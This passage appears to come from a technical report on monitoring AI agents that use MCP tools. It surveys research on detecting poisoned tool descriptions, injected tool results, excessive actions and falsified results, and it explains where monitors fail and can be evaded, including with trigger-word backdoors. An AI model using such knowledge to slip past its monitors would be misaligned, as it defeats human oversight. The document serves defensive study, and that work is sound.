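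| Judgement | The monitor reads | It compares this with | Should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a definition contain instructions to the model? | The tool's name, description and input schema | What the model needs to know to use the tool | A currency converter's description that asks for copies of invoices |
| Does a result contain instructions where data were expected? | The text that a call returns | The kind of data the call should return | An exchange rate followed by a request to email someone |
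| Does a proposed action fit the user's request? | The tool call and its arguments | What the user asked for | An invoice email with an extra recipient |

These judgements are harder because uncompromised tools also give the model instructions. The currency converter's description might include an instruction to use three-letter currency codes, and an error message might include one to try again with a positive amount. The monitor therefore has to decide whether an instruction relates to the tool's function.

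### Instructions in a tool definition

In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate malicious tool descriptions from harmless ones. Such classifiers learn from labelled examples which words and word combinations tend to go with each label. The malicious examples came from MCPTox, and the harmless ones came from the public code of popular MCP servers, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Atlassian. The researchers set aside 142 descriptions for the final test, 48 of them malicious.

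Three classifiers of quite different design correctly labelled all 142 descriptions, of which 48 were malicious and 94 harmless. The pattern-matching rules Cisco publishes for its MCP scanner, used unmodified, caught 10 of the malicious descriptions and flagged 6 of the harmless ones.

The classifiers may have achieved perfect scores by learning to recognise where the descriptions came from, since all the malicious ones came from one collection and all the harmless ones from elsewhere. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been easy, and that their classifiers would struggle with a malicious description unlike those in MCPTox. In one classifier, words such as "must" and "should" pushed the verdict towards malicious, while "get" and "details" pushed it towards harmless. An honest converter whose description included "amounts must be positive" might therefore look slightly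 more suspicious.

The researchers also built a program that runs a classifier just before each tool call. The classifier reads the description of the tool the model selected, then allows or blocks the call. It would miss converter A at this stage, because the model would select the studio's email tool, whose description is harmless. The host could avoid this by running the same classifier when it lists the tools and keeping converter A's definition out of the model's context.

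*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) uses an LLM judge that compares a tool's description with the user's task instead of looking for instructions in it. The judge receives the task, the steps already validated, and the tool's name and description, and decides whether the tool could help directly or by gathering information. Its prompt tells it to approve any tool that is not completely unrelated to the task. This check could block a weather tool during an invoice task, but on its own it would probably approve converter A, because converting currency is relevant to the invoice whatever else the description contains.

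### Instructions in a tool result

Anthropic's Claude Code has one monitor for results and another for actions. By default, the agent used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, but users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In auto mode, the monitors take over most of these approvals.

The result monitor reads file contents, web pages, command output and responses from external tools before they enter the agent's context. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the monitor passes it on with a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to what the user asked for. A false alarm does little harm, since the agent can still use the result. But the agent also reads any hostile text and may obey it. Anthropic gives no error rates for this monitor on its own.

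Google's Chrome browser gives a similar monitor more control over the agent's actions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier that checks each page while the agent's model plans its next step. If the classifier flags a page as a deliberate attempt to manipulate the model, Chrome blocks actions based on that page's content.

Some bad results can be detected without judging their meaning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend checking results for unexpected fields, wrong data types and overlong text. If the converter's schema requires the rate to be a number, a sentence in that field fails the check. For fields that may contain any text, they suggest a classifier that detects a shift from data to instructions. That would suit a converter, because the result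 of a successful call shouldn't need to include instructions. It would be less useful for a tool that reads the studio's email, because customers' emails often contain instructions such as "please send the invoice to our accountant".

### Actions that go beyond the request

Claude Code's action monitor is an LLM judge, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the company described it in March 2026. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the tools' results nor the agent's own explanations. Fixed rules first let through low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the user's project. The judge then decides about the rest:

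1. It answers yes or no to blocking the action, without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
2. If the answer is to block, it considers the same input again and reasons step by step. It checks the action against more than twenty rules about what to block, then against a list of exceptions, then against what the user authorised.
3. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

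The judge interprets authorisation narrowly. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete copies of the code on a shared server, even though that might help. Similarly, a request to send an invoice to a customer wouldn't authorise sending a copy to the converter's publisher.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Excessive actions missed (52 real actions) | Attempts to send out data missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
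|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the reasoning step cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but more dangerous actions got through. The 17 percent miss rate represents about nine of 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

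People can be much worse than monitors at stopping dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request for approval during a coding exercise. The testers refused 143 requests, or 13.6 percent, while the monitor blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers were not working on their own code and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product that uses the monitor.

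Outside evaluators have also tested auto mode. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) describes tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, in which the monitor missed 12 percent of simulated attacks, and 7 percent after improvements. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. This evaluation tested the agent and its monitors together, so it doesn't show how many attacks the monitors stopped and how many the agent would have ignored anyway.

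### Rules, classifiers, judges and baselines

Any of the three judgements can use several types of detector.

| Detector | How it decides | Where it does well | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Matches fixed patterns in the text | Known attacks, at almost no cost | Reworded attacks, and harmless text that quotes an attack |
| Trained classifier | Applies patterns learned from labelled examples | Attacks similar to its examples | Attacks unlike its examples |
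| LLM judge | Interprets the text in response to a written question | Unfamiliar wording, and questions that depend on the user's request | Speed and cost, and text that manipulates the judge |
| Behavioural baseline | Compares a series of events with normal or permitted behaviour | Patterns spread over many messages | Unusual behaviour that is harmless |

SHIELD uses a server's earlier responses as a behavioural baseline for its new ones. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds its baseline from the system's design, as a graph in which agents and tools are points and permitted messages and calls are lines between them. As the system runs, an LLM-based monitor records the actual messages and calls in the same form and looks for differences from the graph. For the studio, the expected path might run from the record of hours to the converter and then to the email tool. An email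 sent before any invoice existed would stand out, even if its text looked ordinary.

### Beside an agent, on the path or listening

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) studies monitors for systems in which several agents share one conversation. The monitors, called Sentinels, report to a Coordinator, which decides how to respond and can quarantine an agent. The paper compares three basic Sentinel placements, which designers can also combine.

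| Placement | What the monitor sees | Can it block a message? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside one agent | That agent's incoming and outgoing messages | Yes | Every agent needs its own monitor |
| As a proxy | All traffic that passes through it | Yes | It can slow or stop the whole system |
| As a listener | A copy of all traffic | No | Alerts come after delivery |

A listener could detect that the studio's agent had sent an invoice to converter A's publisher, and the Coordinator could then quarantine the agent, but the publisher would already have the invoice.

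A proxy can block the email, but it may lack the information to judge it, because an MCP tool call contains the tool's name and arguments but not the user's request. A proxy on the studio's network can read the address on an email, but it can't check whether the user asked the agent to write to that address unless the host also passes on the request. The proxy also misses messages to a local server, because they never leave the user's machine. The host has both the request and the messages.

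Passing a message through an extra component takes little time, but the detector itself can take far longer. Gosmar and Dahl cite a measurement of 7.2 milliseconds for each handoff between agents. In their own tests on a laptop, rules took well under a millisecond per message, while the better LLM judge took 9.5 seconds. If the studio's agent made 20 calls to prepare an invoice, checking each with that judge before sending it would add more than three minutes. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that a judge this slow suits a listener. Faster hardware or a shorter answer, like the yes or no in Claude Code's first step, makes blocking more practical.

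### Testing the Sentinels on 1,000 messages

The version of the study dated 9 November 2026 tests a listener on 1,000 messages written by the language model Grok 4.7. Half are attacks, consisting of 200 prompt injections, 100 attempts to extract data, 100 hallucinations (false or unsupported statements, or prompts meant to produce them), 50 cases of tool abuse and 50 identity attacks. Many of the harmless messages are deliberately difficult, such as authorised data exports and legitimate messages that quote an attack.

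The researchers tested four text-matching rules, a behavioural check and two LLM judges. The behavioural check looks for bursts of messages, repeated wording and sudden changes in length. The judges are Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, open models small enough to run on a laptop. Each judge gives a message five risk scores between 0 and 1, one for each type of attack. The monitor flags the message if the score for prompt injection is at least 0.70 or any other score is at least 0.50.

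| Detector | Attacks caught, of 500 | Harmless messages flagged, of 500 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 130 | 50 | 0.38 |
| Behavioural check | 28 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 4 | 419 | 57 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4, rules or behavioural check | 419 | 84 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 in a cascade | 419 | 57 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 | 217 | 11 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, rules or behavioural check | 276 | 58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 in a cascade | 232 | 23 | 0.61 |

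F1 combines two measures. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, which for Gemma 4 is 419/500 = 0.838. Precision is the share of its alarms that are true, here 419/476 = 0.880. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.880 × 0.838 / (0.880 + 0.838) = 0.86.

Gemma 4 wrongly flagged 57 of 500 benign cases (11%). It caught every attempt to extract data, but only 160 of the 200 prompt injections and 68 of the 100 hallucinations. It caught all 180 attacks the researchers classed as easy and 93 of the 135 they classed as hard.

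The rules look worse here than they might on real traffic. The difficulty levels largely depend on whether an attack contains the phrases the rules look for, so the rules caught 130 easy attacks and none of the others. All 50 of their false alarms came from harmless messages that contained those phrases. A language model wrote the attacks, and an LLM judge may recognise these more easily than attacks written by people.

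Almost every conversation consisted of a single message, which gave the behavioural check little to analyse, so the researchers ran it on another 100 conversations of 7 to 12 messages each. It detected 40 of the 50 hostile conversations, but also flagged all 25 harmless ones in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. Because the check ignores content, Gosmar and Dahl recommend passing its signal to an LLM judge or the Coordinator instead of treating it as a verdict.

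Gemma 4 caught 47 of the 50 tool-abuse messages, which shows that the judge can recognise messages about misusing tools. The messages were worded so that the four rules wouldn't match them, which guaranteed the rules a score of zero. The judge read messages between agents, and no tool ran. The test included no poisoned MCP definitions, altered implementations or false results, so the 94 percent doesn't measure how often a Sentinel would detect converter A, B or C.

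### Combining detectors and setting thresholds

The simplest way to combine detectors is to raise an alarm if any of them does (logical OR). With Gemma 4, this made the monitor worse, because the rules caught no attack that Gemma 4 had missed but flagged 27 harmless messages that it had allowed. With Qwen3, which flags far fewer messages, the rules and the behavioural check caught 59 more attacks but raised 47 more false alarms. When an alarm required both the rules and Gemma 4 to flag a message, false alarms fell to 23, but the monitor caught only the 130 attacks that the rules could find.

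A cascade lets only the most reliable rules act alone and sends every other message to the judge. The cascade tested here used two of the four rules, one for requests for sensitive files and one for attempts to switch off safety restrictions. With Gemma 4, it gave the same totals as the judge alone and saved 89 of the 1,000 calls to the judge.

Even these two rules made mistakes. With Qwen3, the cascade flagged 12 harmless messages that the judge had allowed, so at least 12 of the 89 messages were harmless. Gemma 4 had flagged the same messages itself, so the rules' errors did not add to its total. The cascade therefore saved time without improving accuracy, although the rules might be more reliable on traffic with fewer quoted attacks.

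The choice of threshold affected Qwen3 more than any of these combinations did. To find a better one, the researchers divided each of a message's five risk scores by its default threshold and took the largest ratio. The monitor normally flags a message when this ratio reaches 1. The researchers then used half of the messages to choose a new cut-off for each model and tested it on the other half.

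For Qwen3 the new cut-off was 0.60. A message with a prompt-injection score of 0.45 has a ratio of 0.45/0.70 = 0.64, so the monitor would now flag it. Qwen3's F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.80 and its recall from 0.40 to 0.69, while its false-positive rate rose from 0.016 to 0.041. Gemma 4's F1 barely changed, from 0.876 to 0.885. Qwen3 had recognised many of the attacks that the monitor missed, but had scored them below the old cut-off. A comparison of two judges at the same fixed threshold may therefore reflect how they use the scale.

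### When almost every message is harmless

Half the messages in the test were attacks. In ordinary use attacks are much rarer, which changes what an alarm means. Let p be the share of messages that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are true is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose one message in 1,000 is malicious and the monitor performs as Gemma 4 did:

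0.001 × 0.838 / (0.001 × 0.838 + 0.999 × 0.114) = 0.0073.

Fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are true. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are malicious and the monitor catches about 84 of them, but it also flags about 11,400 harmless ones. If the studio's agent and tools exchanged 200 messages a day, the studio would get about 23 false alarms a day and one true alarm roughly every six days. For half the alarms to be true at the same recall, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 1,200 harmless messages.

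Calibrating a threshold for F1 on a balanced test can lower the share of alarms that are true. On the same traffic, about 2.4 percent of alarms would be true with Qwen3's original threshold and about 1.7 percent with the new one. The new threshold catches many more attacks, but a user who has to read every alarm might prefer the old one. Gosmar and Dahl recommend setting thresholds using traffic from the system the monitor will protect.

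The number of false alarms a user can tolerate also depends on what happens after each one. When Claude Code's action monitor wrongly blocks something, the agent usually finds another way and nobody has to read an alert. A Sentinel's false alarm may lead the Coordinator to quarantine a benign agent. The calculation assumes that recall stays at 0.84, but detection falls when attackers adapt to a monitor.

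### Text that targets the monitor

An LLM judge has to read text that an attacker may have written, which can include instructions to the judge as well as the agent. He et al. assume that their monitor is not compromised, so their work leaves this problem unsolved. Designers have responded by limiting what the judge reads, separating it from the agent's model and preventing it from taking actions.

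Claude Code's action monitor does not receive tool results, which are the usual route for hostile text. If a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a web address and the agent tries to do so, the monitor can still block the attempt because the user never asked for it. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor, since a manipulated agent could argue persuasively for a dangerous action. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, recommend examining the agent's reasoning for signs that a poisoned tool definition has influenced it. Examining the reasoning can reveal a bad intention before any harmful action, while checking actions still works when the reasoning looks innocent.

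In Anthropic's tests, its monitor caught fewer excessive actions when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Limiting the monitor's inputs also removes useful evidence. Suppose the user asks the agent to email an invoice and the agent looks up the customer's address in a file. The monitor sees an address that the user never mentioned, and can't tell whether it came from the customer record or from converter A's description. Anthropic accepts this loss in exchange for better protection against manipulation. A stricter design could give the monitor only fields with fixed types, such as amounts and currency codes.

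Chrome's User Alignment Critic approves or rejects a proposed action based on information about that action, and receives no unfiltered web content. It runs on a separate model, so a web page that misleads the planning model doesn't automatically mislead the critic. However, both models are versions of Google's Gemini and might respond similarly to the same hostile text if it reached them. Parker gives no error rates for the critic.

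Limiting the inputs in this way can't protect a monitor that judges definitions or results, because it has to read the untrusted text. Such a monitor can still run without tools of its own. For example, the Sentinels' LLM judges return only risk scores and short explanations in a fixed format, which ordinary software checks. Hostile text can trick such a judge into giving a wrong score, but the judge can't email an invoice because it has no email tool.

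## What content monitoring cannot detect

Converter B returns the right number of dollars while its code copies the studio's invoices to another address. A semantic monitor can read B's description, the agent's call and the result without finding anything wrong, because an honest converter would produce exactly the same text. A short argument explains why a better monitor wouldn't help:

1. A monitor's verdict depends only on what the monitor observes.
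2. Some compromised tools leave everything it observes unchanged.
3. No improvement in the monitor's judgement can therefore reveal those tools.

### The argument applied to converter B

A monitor's verdict also depends on its training, and on chance if it is a language model that samples its answers. Both factors are the same for the honest converter and B. Suppose a monitor flags 30 percent of the honest converter's results. It will also flag 30 percent of B's, because the text is the same. Its recall then equals its false-positive rate, and the studio could do just as well by flagging 30 percent of conversions at random.

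Whether the monitor can distinguish B from the honest version depends on what the studio shows it. The MCP messages are identical, and B sends the invoices over its own network connection, which doesn't pass through the host. But reading files takes time, so a monitor that recorded the length of each call might notice that B was slower, though this would be a weak clue because network delays vary. B is also a local server, so the studio could give the judge its source code, which shows the copying.

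In both cases the monitor does better because it has more evidence. The argument therefore applies only to a monitor with a particular set of observations. It does not apply to converter A, whose request for copies of invoices is in the description the monitor reads. A better judge could catch that request.

### A limit on what samples can reveal

Many compromised tools do change their output, but only slightly or rarely. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that covers these tools as well as B. The paper compares a clean version of an AI system with a tampered one, and the same proof applies to a single tool.

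For a given input, each version produces its possible outputs with certain probabilities. The total variation distance (TV) between the versions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same output. The average output shift, ε, is the average of this distance over the inputs that the tests draw:

ε = average over inputs x of TV(clean(x), tampered(x)).

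A monitor examines N independent inputs with their outputs and then either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its distinguishing advantage is the difference that tampering makes to the probability of an alarm. The theorem limits this difference:

|Pr(alarm | tampered) − Pr(alarm | clean)| ≤ Nε.

To see why, suppose we replace N samples from the clean version, one at a time, with samples from the tampered version. Each replacement changes the probability of any event, including an alarm, by at most ε, so all N replacements change the probability of an alarm by at most Nε. This holds however the monitor reaches its verdict, so the limit is the same for a keyword rule and for the best language model.

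Suppose a converter gives a wrong answer to one conversion in 1,000 and is otherwise honest, so that ε = 0.001. For a monitor that examines 100 conversions,

Nε = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

If this monitor raises a false alarm on 5 percent of clean converters, it can detect the tampered one at most 15 percent of the time. This limit is close to the best possible, because the chance of at least one wrong answer in 100 conversions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

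When ε = 0, the advantage is N × 0 = 0, however many conversions the monitor examines. This applies to converter B because none of its harm appears in its output.

When ε is above zero, enough samples will eventually reveal the difference. Su and colleagues show that some test has an error of at most δ once

N ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 7.4 million conversions. The converter in the example is easier to catch, because an observer who can recognise a wrong answer has a 95 percent chance of seeing one within about 3,000 conversions. Both figures assume that the observer knows how the clean version would behave.

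They also depend on the choice of test inputs. A converter that falsifies only amounts above a million euros has ε = 0 on a set of tests that stops at 10,000 euros, however much money it diverts in use. A tester who guesses the right kind of input can find the fault at once. One who tries inputs at random needs 1/ρ attempts on average, where ρ is the share of inputs that trigger the bad behaviour. If ρ is one in 10,000, that is 10,000 attempts.

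### Judges and hashes on DIB-Bench

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, DIB-Bench, to test how much this limit affects real evaluators. Each system combines a language model with instructions, tool specifications, document search, software libraries and a final step that processes the output. They compared a clean version with six tampered ones, each altered in a single component. They gave every version 120 synthetic tasks, such as choosing a tool, applying a policy or refusing to reveal a secret. Using three pairs of models, with three repetitions of each, they produced 7,560 scored examples.

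Three kinds of evaluator then accepted or rejected each output: fixed rules, a judge based on the open model Qwen3-8B, and one based on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Separately, a hash check compared each system with its manifest, a list of its components and their hashes. The table shows the percentage each method accepted.

| Version of the system | Rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano | Manifest hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
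| Clean | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Different model | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 | 0 |
| Altered instructions | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0 |
| Altered tool specification | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 | 0 |
| Altered document search | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 | 0 |
| Altered library record | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Altered final processing | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 | 0 |
| Average of the six tampered versions | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 | 0 |

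The experiment by Su and colleagues supports the claim that a more capable judge doesn't automatically notice more tampering. They go further and conclude that stronger evaluators notice less, since average acceptance rises from 88.6 percent for the rules to 94.1 percent for GPT-5-nano. The acceptance rates for clean content weaken that conclusion. GPT-5-nano accepted nearly everything, and its clean and tampered rates differ by 5.6 percentage points. The difference is 9.0 points for the rules and 10.6 for Qwen3-8B, so Qwen3-8B, in the middle of their ranking, was the best at telling clean content from tampered content. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, and the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning effort.

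The judges were also assessing the quality of each output, and a tampered system can still produce correct outputs. When told to look for signs that the system had departed from its declared policy, GPT-5-nano flagged 54.0 percent of clean outputs and 52.6 percent of those produced under altered instructions, so this prompt made it no better at telling them apart. The judge received only outputs, not execution logs, so the experiment doesn't measure what a judge could do with a record of the files and network addresses that a system had used.

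Outputs revealed tampering when a task tested the behaviour that had changed. On tasks about secrets, the rules accepted none of the outputs produced with altered final processing, and on tasks about choosing tools, they accepted 64 percent of those produced with an altered tool specification. Stricter rules cut the average acceptance of tampered outputs to 73.1 percent, but they also accepted only 85.4 percent of clean ones. A studio that required a 90 percent pass rate under the stricter rules would therefore reject the clean system as well as all six tampered ones.

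The pattern was similar on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems that the researchers hadn't written. The clean systems solved 27.7 percent and the tampered ones 27.6 percent.

### What the hashes missed and what they flagged

The manifest hashes scored perfectly because every alteration in the main experiment affected a component that the manifest listed. Su and colleagues therefore ran four more tests, of 120 tasks each. Two changed something that the manifest omitted. One changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the other changed the chat template, the fixed text and markers that software wraps around each message before the model reads it. The remaining two tests made harmless changes to components in the manifest.

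| Change | Listed in the manifest? | Outputs that changed | Hash check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher sampling temperature | No | 33.3% | Passed |
| Extra instruction in the chat template | No | 77.5% | Passed |
| Instructions reworded with the same meaning | Yes | 0% | Failed |
| Minor library update | Yes | 0% | Failed |

Using the hash check to judge whether the system still behaved as before would have given the wrong answer in all four tests. When a hash did fail, the failure at least showed which component had changed.

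In another experiment, researchers added an instruction that took effect only when a request contained a particular word. On ordinary tasks, the tampered system made the same decisions as the clean one, but on 58 requests containing the word, 81.0 percent of its outputs were harmful. The hash check caught this version because the instruction was in a component listed in the manifest. When the instruction was in an unlisted component, the system passed the hash check, its outputs on ordinary tasks gave no warning, and 86.2 percent of its outputs on requests containing the word were harmful.

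Su and colleagues treat the first of these systems as a case of ε = 0 on ordinary tasks. Identical decisions on about 120 tasks don't establish that, since the true share of differing decisions could still be as high as 2.5 percent. The practical lesson still holds, because few users would run enough tests to find so small a difference. Adding the missing component to the manifest fixes this problem. Su and colleagues don't cover attackers who can forge the manifest, and that risk is a reason to prefer hardware attestation on machines that support it.

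### False results that look plausible

Converter C returns "2400 EUR = 2704.80 USD, rate 1.127" on a day when the true rate is 1.15. Unlike B, it changes its output, and it does so on every conversion, so ε = 1. Someone who knew the true rate could detect the error from a single sample, but the monitor doesn't have that rate. It can check the multiplication, which is correct, and 1.127 dollars is a believable price for a euro. If the publisher signed the result, the signature would also be valid.

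In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested how agents handle altered tool results. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, asks an agent questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and its tool runs the tool normally, then changes the answer before passing it on. The table might show that Store B took $450,000, while the agent reads that Store A did. The source table is unchanged, so an agent that rechecks it can still find the right answer.

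The researchers ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks, once with true results and once with false ones. The last column covers only the runs in which the agent received a false result, and gives the share in which it adopted the false answer without any check or comment.

| Framework | Success with true results | Success with false results | Runs that received a false result | False answer adopted without a check |
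|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 86% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 74% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 86% | 27% |

Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. The effect on agents that received a false result was larger than these figures, which include the 14 to 26 percent of runs that never received one. Across the three frameworks, false results also reduced other models' average success on 34 numerical tasks, from 99 to 49 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 99 to 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

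### Trying again and checking the source

Tao and Yin also tested whether agents recover on a second attempt. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 and falsified only the first suitable result, so all later results were true. With a single attempt, the agent succeeded in 89 percent of the 118 tasks. When it started again without seeing its first answer, it succeeded in all of them. When it received its first answer with an instruction to verify it, it succeeded in 90 percent, and adding a checklist of common errors raised this to 97 percent.

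Telling the agent to verify probably worked better than these figures suggest. A program scored the answers, and two people separately checked its scoring on a sample of 20 tasks, ten of them new. They judged all 20 of the verifying agent's answers correct, whereas the program had accepted only 16. Even so, verification had no clear advantage over an ordinary retry, which also gave the agent another chance to receive a true result.

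A retry doesn't help if the tool gives the same false answer again, as converter C would. The researchers tested this on 24 questions about three public data sets, covering penguins, cars and bicycle hire. After a first attempt based on a false result, the agent either started again or reviewed its earlier work, with a new result from the same tool in both cases. The researchers ran each question twice per condition.

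| Second attempt | Correct when the new result was true | Correct when it was false again |
|---|---|---|
| Started afresh | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Reviewed the earlier work | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The agent could have found the right answer even when the tool repeated its false one. The rows of data and other calculations were still correct, so it could have checked a false average by asking for the total and the count. It never did so successfully in the 96 runs with a false second result. In a separate check on the synthetic tables, a script programmed to always go back to the raw data recovered the right answer in all 119 tasks where the researchers could confirm that the false result mattered.

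The agent was much better at noticing results that contradicted themselves. Each result gave the same number three times, in slightly different formats. The agent's first answer was right in 20 of 24 cases when the researchers changed only one of the three, but in none when they changed all three consistently. Converter C's result is consistent, because its false sum follows from its false rate.

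The agent had no separate source in any of these experiments. Every check in the 133 original table tasks used the same files, so no amount of checking would have revealed an error in a file.

### How often agents pass on what a tool returns

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often models accept false tool results, including when they already know the right answer. They gave 14 models a web search tool for 418 factual questions, a second agent that summarised 45 documents, and a program that ran calculations for 300 arithmetic problems. In each case they replaced the relevant part of the tool's result with something false but plausible. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content reached the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same share among questions that the model usually answered correctly without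 a tool.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did only somewhat better on a subset of 90 search questions. They adopted the false answer in 49 to 59 percent of cases and had override rates of 33 to 40 percent.

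Adopting a false tool result isn't always a mistake in judgement, since people give agents tools to learn things the model doesn't know, such as an exchange rate. The search questions about fast-changing facts are the closest match to converter C, with a pooled adoption rate of 76.6 percent. Agents adopted obvious errors less often. When search results gave an answer that belonged to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, agents repeated it 12.6 percent of the time. For calculations, the models adopted 56.3 percent of plausible false results with the right sign and 14.7 percent of false results with the wrong sign.

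Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2 percent of the answers that contained false content included a warning to the user about it. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer. Excluding that model, the figure was 1.5 percent.

Some agents showed doubt in their reasoning, where a monitor could have found it. In the calculation test, one Qwen3 model mentioned a conflict in 87.9 percent of the cases in which it then gave the false answer, and the correct value in 73.0 percent. A monitor would have found a strong clue in the reasoning but none in the final answers, which carried no warning. For GPT-5.4-mini, the reasoning was much less useful. OpenAI provides only summaries of it, and 4.1 percent of the available summaries mentioned a conflict.

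Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on three models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. The classifiers separated true calculation results from false ones almost perfectly, probably because the models could estimate the answers themselves. If a model has no way of knowing today's exchange rate, its activations would be unlikely to show the same difference between 1.15 and 1.127.

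### Instructions to verify

The researchers then added instructions to the prompts of six of the models. One instruction told the model to compare tool results with its own knowledge, another to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and another to report conflicts to the user. The table gives the adoption rates for false results.

| Added instruction | Web search | Summaries | Calculations |
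|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare with own knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify with further tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Yang and colleagues favour the instruction to verify, which lowered adoption of false results for all three tools and barely affected accuracy when the results were true. The instruction to compare lowered adoption more for searches and summaries, but it also made the models less likely to use true results, and their accuracy with true search results fell from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. Labelling a search result as low-reliability reduced average adoption to 70.3 percent, about as much as the instruction to verify did.

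These gains are modest, partly because the extra calls went to the same corrupted tool, so an agent that followed the instruction to verify often received the same false answer again. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of agents that solve mathematical problems, distinguishes recomputation, in which the agent repeats the disputed call, from cross-checking, in which it uses a different method. One agent in the study asked a tool to solve x² − 11x + 24 = 0 and received only the answer 8. The agent then factored the expression itself into (x − 3)(x − 8) and found the missing answer, 3. Repeating the call would have exposed the error only if the tool had answered differently the second time.

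A separate checking tool may make a much larger difference. In an early run described in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 could check an item's assigned code against a reliable source before answering, and it adopted none of 96 false codes. In two later runs without that option, it adopted 14 and 7 of 24 false codes that arrived as tool results. The early run also used different wording and tools, so the checking tool may not account for the whole difference.

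### Evidence that would expose B and C

The studio can catch converter C by comparing its rate with one from another source, such as a central bank. Legitimate sources differ a little, because they quote rates at different times and some include a fee, so the comparison needs a tolerance. C's rate is 2 percent too low, so a tolerance of 1 percent would flag it. A more cautious thief could stay within the tolerance, but would then gain at most 27.60 dollars on this invoice instead of 55.20. The host can make the comparison with a few lines of ordinary code, which will run every time, even when the agent would not have checked the rate itself.

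The second source has to be independent. Tao and Yin distinguish repeating a computation from getting the data from a different origin, and a second converter may do only the first. If both converters get their rates from the same service and someone has altered that service, both will return 1.127. If two independent sources give different rates, the studio would need a third source or a person to decide which is wrong. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, even those systems seldom check a tool's output by independently repeating the work.

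Checking converter B's results against a second source cannot reveal that it is compromised, because the results are correct. Detecting the compromise requires a trusted reference for its code or a record of what the code does as it runs.

| Extra evidence | Converter B | Converter C |
|---|---|---|
| A second source for the result | No difference to find | Exposes the false rate if the sources are independent |
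| Hashes of an honest version | Expose B if it replaced that version | Expose altered code, but not a false rate from the rate service |
| Recorded responses from an honest version | No difference to find | Can expose false rates for past dates, but not for today |
| A record of execution | Shows the program opening the invoice folder and sending data to another address | Shows only the expected request to the rate service |

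If B was harmful when the studio first installed it, there is no harmless version to compare it with, and the execution record is the only evidence in the table that would expose it. C would look normal in a record that listed only files and addresses. If the record also included the data the rate service sent, it could show 1.15 going into the converter and 1.127 coming out, which would place the fault in the converter's own code.

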